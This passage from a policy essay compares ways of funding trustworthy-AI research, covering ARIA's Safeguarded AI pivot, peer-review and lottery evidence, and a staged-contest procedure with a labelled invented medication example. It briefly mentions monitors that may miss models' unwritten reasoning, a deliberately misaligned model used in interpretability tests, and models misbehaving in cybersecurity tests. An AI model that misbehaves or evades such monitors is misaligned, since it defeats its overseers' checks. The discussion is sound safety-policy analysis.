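P(someone is harmed with the controller, but would not be if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

This excludes accidents that would have happened anyway, but it requires a model of what would happen with and without the controller. Dalrymple expected people to audit that model.

The plan is unusually clear about what each part of the programme had to prove. Dalrymple paired each part with an objection critics make to the whole idea.

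| Part | Objection | Planned answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | A tool that lets experts without mathematical training write models and specifications | Expanded |
| Machine learning | A provably safe system could not compete | A controller with a proved limit on risk that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | Cancelled in November 2025 |
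| Applications | Organisations would use ordinary AI anyway | An organisation using a safeguarded system in practice | Moved to cybersecurity in 2026 |

ARIA divided the money differently in each part of the programme. For the theory behind the scaffolding, it planned 10 to 16 awards totalling up to £3.5 million in the first year, according to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*. Nine teams explored applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). But for machine learning, ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit organisation. Dalrymple wanted this work in one secure institution because the methods could also help people misuse AI. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

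ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA in November 2025, Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought most of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably select nobody. When he told a colleague this, the colleague asked whether they should stop the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed to do so.

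How much the award would add to companies' own work depended on the forecast. Suppose the award had a 50 per cent chance of producing the abilities, independently of what companies did. If companies had a 30 per cent chance of producing them anyway, the award would raise the chance of success by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or 35 percentage points. If the companies' chance were 80 per cent, the award would add only 10 points.

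Later evidence supports part of Dalrymple's forecast. Claude Opus 5.5's success on the VeriContest theorems suggests that a special award for proof search would have added little. But the cancelled work also included modelling physical systems and training controllers that are easy to verify, and success with computer programs is weak evidence about those. The cancellation also removed the programme's most useful experiment, a comparison of certified and uncertified controllers that would have measured how much performance is lost by requiring a guarantee. Nothing in the new plan clearly replaces it.

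Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write software, specifications and proofs. As the agents take over more of the proof writing, mistakes in the specifications become a larger share of the remaining risk, so part of the money is for helping people write and inspect specifications. Another part is for deciding whose preferences a specification should reflect.

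Ammann's second reason for the change is that timely international agreement now seems less likely. Under the original plan, a successful demonstration was meant to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now wants to make society more resilient instead. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper around one company's model gives little protection if attackers can use another model without one.

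Cybersecurity suits the new plan because software is easier to model than a hospital or a supply chain, and because HACMS had already shown that verified code could withstand expert attackers. In its May call, ARIA planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each system. ARIA has since announced eight projects with £22 million in total funding, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android phones.

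The red team directly tests whether the proofs cover the properties that matter. But ARIA won't learn from this whether formal proof is the best use of the money, because a rival team might find and repair more weaknesses by having AI search ordinary code. ARIA could find out by giving both teams the same software, budget and attackers. Ammann says other questions remain open, including how far people can rely on the AI agents that do the work and how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

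ARIA deserves credit for changing course before spending the £18 million. But the decision was easier than most, because no winning team had yet hired staff and Dalrymple could attribute the change to unexpected progress elsewhere rather than to a failure of his own idea. A funder that has to stop a project halfway because the approach is disappointing faces much more resistance.

### Calls that name a problem

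Some funders describe what they want to understand or prevent and let applicants choose the method. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, has three aims. The first is to explain and forecast why AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend. The second is to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions. The third is to oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and groups of systems that interact. Applicants may propose work outside the agenda's listed questions if it clearly serves one of these aims.

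One question on the agenda is which properties of a strong model a weaker supervisor can reliably verify. A neuro-symbolic team could propose a proof checker, while another team could train a small network to monitor a large one. Advocates of either approach would also have to answer the agenda's questions about what evidence would justify relying on a test outside the conditions in which researchers developed it, and what would falsify the claim that it is reliable there.

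An open call can still favour some methods through its choice of problems. Much of the Schmidt agenda concerns what large models learn in training and how they behave under pressure. Researchers who already study these models will more easily write a convincing proposal than a team that wants to replace part of the model with a planner. This bias is milder than requiring a particular architecture, but a funder that looked only at the rules for applicants could miss it.

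The British government's Alignment Project is similarly broad. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the programme chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science, with an average award of £450,000. ARIA has also taken this approach in a newer programme, Scaling Trust. *UK's ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research* (Almeida, 2026) says the programme offers nearly £50 million for work on how AI agents can safely deal with one another on people's behalf. Projects could request between £100,000 and £3 million, for 3 to 18 months.

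Opening a call to every method is not enough to show which method is better. If 60 teams study different problems and choose their own measures, each may succeed by its own measure and leave the funder unable to compare them, much as ARPA was unable to compare its speech systems in 1976. Shared tests solved that problem for speech because everyone agreed on what a correct transcript was. Trustworthiness has no single score, so a funder would need separate tests for properties such as robustness and calibration, and would have to accept that different methods might do best on different tests.

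### What the US National Science Foundation funds

A country's total spending on trustworthy AI is hard to judge from individual programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates such spending by the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research. The analysts drew a random sample of 100 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, discarded those that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by reading their titles and summaries.

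They estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of the directorate's AI money went to projects mainly about trustworthy AI, which they define as robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. Robustness received about 6 per cent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 per cent each. Privacy's share rose from under 1 per cent to roughly 5 or 6 per cent. Including projects with trustworthiness as a secondary aim brings the total to about 18 per cent. NSF's special programmes on trustworthy AI were far smaller, at around $20 million a year out of nearly $800 million for AI.

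The analysts found no overall trend, but their sample could easily have missed one. If 60 of the 100 grants in a year were about AI and 12 per cent of those concerned trustworthiness, the estimate would rest on about seven grants and have a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. The figures also stop in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what NSF funds now.

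The categories are a bigger problem than the dates when choosing between neural and neuro-symbolic methods. A grant to make a network robust by training it on harder examples counts the same as a grant to put a shield around it. NSF could make such estimates far more useful by recording each project's method alongside its aim and, when the project ends, the neural baseline the researchers compared it with.

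## A procedure for choosing among technical approaches

Research funders usually choose projects by peer review, in which experts score written proposals. A funder comparing approaches to trustworthy AI needs to know how well these scores predict results and when a test would predict them better.

### How well review scores predict results

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) analysed 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, all with scores in the best 20 per cent. Better scores went with more citations, but accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If the agency had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have funded 58 per cent of the more cited half, compared with 50 per cent if it had chosen at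 random. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

These grants had already passed a demanding review, so the results show only that panels have difficulty ranking good applications. Fang and colleagues accept that panels can separate sound applications from seriously flawed ones. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research has made anything more reliable.

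Scores can still contain useful information below the funding line. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) studied 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had added a tenth more places and filled them by average score, the extra papers would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for later citations than papers drawn by lot. Some funders have tried a "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel, but in this study papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than papers drawn by lot. However, the reviewers were judging finished papers, which is easier than judging plans, and Wang measured average citations rather than rare breakthroughs.

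Adding reviewers makes scores more consistent. In a British trial described in the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Averaging out independent errors would produce about the same increase. But averaging cannot remove a bias that most reviewers share, and there is some evidence that they share a bias against new ideas.

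Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 research proposals to each of 142 reviewers, which gave 2,130 scores, and hid the applicants' names. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower out of ten than the most distant reviewers. Highly novel proposals, measured by the share of their keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature, also got lower scores. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of a 2012 version, each standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points.

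The novelty result is the weaker of the two, because nobody can assign novelty at random. It comes from 689 of the scores and depends on statistical adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record and other features. Without those adjustments, the penalty was about a tenth as large and could have been due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

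If the result about closeness holds in AI, neuro-symbolic specialists may be harder on neuro-symbolic proposals than outsiders are. Every proposal should therefore have the same mix of specialist and outside reviewers.

### Lotteries and contests

When reviewers cannot tell good proposals apart, a funder can draw lots. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, began doing this in 2017 in "Experiment!", a programme for risky ideas with grants of up to €120,000. In each round, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals. The foundation then drew the same number from a drum containing every eligible proposal. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60 per cent of the projects in each group led to publications.

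By that measure the jury did no better than chance, but the sample may have been too small to detect a substantial difference. The programme funded only 183 projects, including those from before the lottery. Even if each method had selected half of them, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 14 percentage points.

The British Academy has used a lottery for its small humanities and social science grants since 2022. About 60 per cent of applications pass a quality check and go into the draw. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications have risen from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it is too early to measure research results.

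Another German foundation holds its lottery before the review, as *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 short outlines, drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible ones, and only then asked for full proposals. Reviewers chose 152 of the 461 that arrived. Luebber and colleagues estimate from self-reported hours that the process cost €4.2 million, mostly in applicants' time, compared with €13.1 million for an ordinary review. This saved money, but the lottery rejected more than nine tenths of the eligible outlines without review.

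*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a lottery among all proposals above a threshold can also reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds. A funder can reduce this risk by funding the clear winners and drawing lots only near the budget limit. The UK Metascience Unit ran simulations and trials of that version and judged the evidence insufficient to call it highly effective. Lotteries look reasonable for large numbers of small grants, but they are a poor way to decide which approach should get tens of millions, because a funder can learn much more by testing the approaches.

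A prize pays for results, so the funder does not have to predict who will succeed. Progress in the ARC-AGI-2 contest was very fast, although open language models also improved a great deal in that time. But entrants bear the cost of failure, which discourages teams without other money. A staged contest reduces this problem by giving several teams modest grants, testing what they build, and giving more money to those that do well. The procedure below is a staged contest with additions that help a funder learn why a system did well.

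### Choosing the outcome, the rivals and the forecasts

The funder should begin by specifying an outcome and a setting rather than a method. For example, it could aim for fewer dangerous medication orders to reach patients in ordinary hospitals, without more work for pharmacists. If it instead requires neuro-symbolic prescribing software, as DARPA's ANSR programme required hybrid methods, it cannot learn from the programme whether something else works better.

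The next step is to list every serious way of achieving the outcome. For software that checks medication orders, there are at least five.

| Approach | What a team might build | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic design | A language model extracts the drug, dose and patient details, and a solver checks them against written rules | The model misreads a detail, or a rule is missing |
| Training-based alignment | A model that has learned to be careful and admit doubt | Nothing enforces a rule |
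| Interpretability | Tools that search the model's internal activity for signs of guessing | The tools may misinterpret the activity |
| Monitoring | A second model that reviews each decision | Both models may make the same mistake |
| Formal verification of ordinary software | A proof that no order can reach the dispensary without a completed check | The check itself may be wrong |

Companies already pay for some of this work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for example, describes research on methods and data for training its Claude models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The list should still include these approaches, because they may solve the problem without the funder's help. Philanthropic funders can support several approaches at once. The projects in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include formal verification of software, interpretability, and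 a study of whether monitoring a model's written reasoning significantly improves safety.

Before any test, the teams and some outsiders should record the scores they expect and the probability that each system will meet its target. This makes a bad result harder to explain away. It also helps the funder learn whose judgement to trust. One common measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a team gives its system an 80 per cent chance of meeting a target, an outsider gives it 30 per cent, and the system fails. The team scores 0.64 and the outsider 0.09, where lower is better. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but an average over many forecasts is informative.

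Anthropic has published goals in roughly this form. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October. The deadline and the planned comparison make the promise easy to check. But Anthropic stated only "moderate confidence", which nobody can score, and it judged the result itself.

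### Making the comparison fair

An evaluator who builds none of the systems should test them all on the same hidden cases. Otherwise each team will tend to choose cases that suit its method. The teams also need equal budgets, which should include computing and the hours people spend writing rules or labelling data.

One team should build the baseline from a current frontier model and any tools it can call, with the same funding and incentive to win as the other teams. Published studies often use weak baselines, and a baseline soon becomes weak if nobody wants to improve it. The evaluator should rerun the test with the newest public model at each stage.

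The evaluator should also test each neuro-symbolic system with its symbolic part removed. If the score barely changes, the language model accounts for most of the performance. The evaluator should then test a version that replaces the solver with a second neural network, since any second check might catch some errors, and credit the solver only with its improvement over that version.

Combining all the results into one score would hide the reasons for them. The evaluator should therefore report these separately:

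- how often the system breaks a written rule, judged on the true facts and not on its own reading of them
- how much worse it does in unfamiliar conditions
- how often it abstains
- what it costs to build and run
- how often it obeys the rules but still does the wrong thing

The last of these is a specification error. Marra and colleagues point out that the value of built-in knowledge depends on whether it is still valid in a new setting. For example, a dose limit for adults may be dangerous in a children's hospital. Pharmacists would have to judge these cases by what is good for the patient.

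### Stage gates and a reserve

Before the tests, the funder should write down which results would lead it to expand, redirect or end each line of work. Otherwise, a team with disappointing results can always ask for another year, and a funder who likes the team can always find a reason to agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement* reports that evaluations of US government programmes routinely finished after the budget decisions they should have informed. A funder can avoid this by planning the test schedule back from the date of the budget decision.

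Redirecting a line of research makes sense when its original aim looks too hard but its people and tools are useful for something else. Anthropic's interpretability team described such a change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. This had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

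The need for the work had also changed. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so a monitor that only reads their text may miss more. Anthropic also wanted to know why its models had misbehaved in incidents such as those in the cybersecurity tests. It already uses monitors based on the new tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A funder that had ended its interpretability grants because full understanding was too hard would have lost people who could do this more practical work.

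Some of the best options will not exist when the programme starts, so the funder should hold back a reserve. For example, one of the text-translation methods appeared in May 2026, so a funder that had committed its whole budget in January could not have supported work on it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The description must be informative for the reconstruction to be accurate, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. In a test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than without it.

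Small grants are the best use of most of the reserve. Reviewers can reject the weak proposals, fund the clear winners, and choose among the rest by lottery. The funder should not use the reserve to keep funding a line of research that has failed its gate.

### An invented example: checking medication orders

Suppose a health charity has £12 million to improve software that checks medication orders. Every figure in this example is invented. The charity gives £1 million to each of the five approaches, £1 million to a team using the best frontier model, and £2 million to an independent evaluator. It keeps £3 million for a second stage and £1 million as a reserve.

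The test consists of 20,000 past orders, half from hospitals like those that supplied the training data and half from a hospital with different software and drug names. Of these orders, 2,000 are dangerous. Written rules, such as dose limits for patients with poor kidney function, cover 1,600 of them, but no rule covers the other 400. Each system either approves an order or refers it to a pharmacist. Dangerous orders are much rarer in practice, but the test includes 2,000 because with only 200, a fall from 25 wrong approvals to 16 could easily be luck.

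The charity sets the gates in advance:

- Enlarge a line if it approves at least a third fewer dangerous orders than the baseline and refers at most 10 per cent of the safe ones.
- Redirect it if it misses that target but at least halves one kind of error, and removing its special component makes the gain disappear.
- End it if it is less than 10 per cent better than the baseline on every kind of error.

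Research lines that fall in between share the remaining money and must pass one more test. Verified software must meet a separate condition because it protects against program faults, not bad judgement.

| System (invented results) | Rule-breaking orders approved, familiar hospitals (of 800) | Rule-breaking orders approved, unfamiliar hospital (of 800) | Other dangerous orders approved (of 400) | Safe orders referred (of 18,000) | Cost per order | Second-stage money |
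|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier baseline | 60 | 90 | 100 | 900 | 4p | £0.4m |
| Neuro-symbolic | 10 | 80 | 220 | 1,500 | 6p | £0.8m |
| Neuro-symbolic, solver removed | 65 | 95 | 105 | 950 | 4p | – |
| Alignment training | 55 | 85 | 95 | 1,000 | 4p | None |
| Interpretability | 60 | 90 | 95 | 1,000 | 9p | None |
| Monitoring | 30 | 50 | 80 | 1,600 | 5p | £1.2m |
| Verified software | 60 | 90 | 100 | 900 | 4p | £0.6m |

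Monitoring approved 160 dangerous orders, against 250 for the baseline, so the charity expands monitoring. Part of the gain could come from referring more orders, although the baseline would still have approved about 240 dangerous orders if it had referred extra orders at random until it reached 1,600 safe referrals. A baseline tuned to be more cautious would be a harder comparison, and the evaluator should run it before the second stage.

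The neuro-symbolic system approved 310 dangerous orders, more than the baseline, so a funder using a single score would have eliminated it. Separate scores show more clearly what went wrong. In familiar hospitals, the solver cut rule-breaking approvals from 65 to 10. It barely helped in the unfamiliar hospital, where the language model misread local drug names. The solver also doubled approvals of other dangerous orders, because it approved everything the rules allowed, including orders the language model was uncertain about.

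The charity therefore redirects this line toward a design in which the solver can block an order but cannot approve one that the language model would refer. If that brings the last kind of error back to 105 and nothing else changes, the total will fall to 10 + 80 + 105 = 195. To reach the target of 166, the team must also remove about 30 of the errors in the unfamiliar hospital. The team records both forecasts before the next test.

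Alignment training and interpretability fall short on every kind of error, so the charity stops funding them for this job, though they may still be worth funding for others. The evaluator tests the verified software by crashing or disconnecting parts of each system 500 times. The baseline lets 35 orders through unchecked, while the verified version lets none through and so meets its gate. The charity pays the verified-software team to build the same protection around the other systems.

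### Objections

Teams can do well on a shared test by tailoring their systems to it. Schmidt Sciences complains that many current tests are easy to "train to". Hiding the test cases helps only if teams cannot submit repeatedly. Suppose a team submits 20 versions that are all as good as the baseline and make independent errors. By luck alone, the best-scoring version would approve about 28 fewer dangerous orders than average. The evaluator should therefore accept one version per stage and write new cases for each stage. The winner should then go through a trial in working hospitals before anyone relies on it.

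Tests also favour mature methods, as shown by how long neural networks took to succeed in speech recognition. A funder can give a young approach an easier first target, such as improving on its own previous score, and a fixed date for joining the shared test. This will sometimes prolong funding for a bad idea, so only a small share of the money should be spent this way.

Basic research may have no meaningful score for years. A theorem about when guarantees on components extend to a whole system will not prevent a medication error next month. Such research needs a separate budget, awarded by peer review and perhaps a lottery, and the funder should judge each project by whether it answers its research question. Applicants should have to choose between the two budgets at the start, so that a team that fails a practical test can't then claim it was doing basic research.

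A hospital could use several approaches together, so treating them as rivals can also be a mistake. In the invented example, monitoring leaves 160 of the baseline's 250 errors, and the redesigned solver might leave 195. If they catch errors independently, a system with both would leave about 125 (250 × 0.64 × 0.78). If the monitor already catches every error the solver catches, 160 would remain and the solver would add nothing. The second stage should therefore test combinations and pay for what each part adds to the best system so far.

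Fast progress can make a gate out of date before anyone reaches it. Setting targets relative to the current baseline helps, because they then move as models improve. If a new model approved only 120 dangerous orders on its own, the monitor's score of 160 with an older model would no longer justify its grant, and the evaluator would have to retest the monitor with the new model. The funder can also agree in advance that such a result triggers an early review. This is better than scheduling more frequent gates, which would make teams spend too much time preparing for tests.
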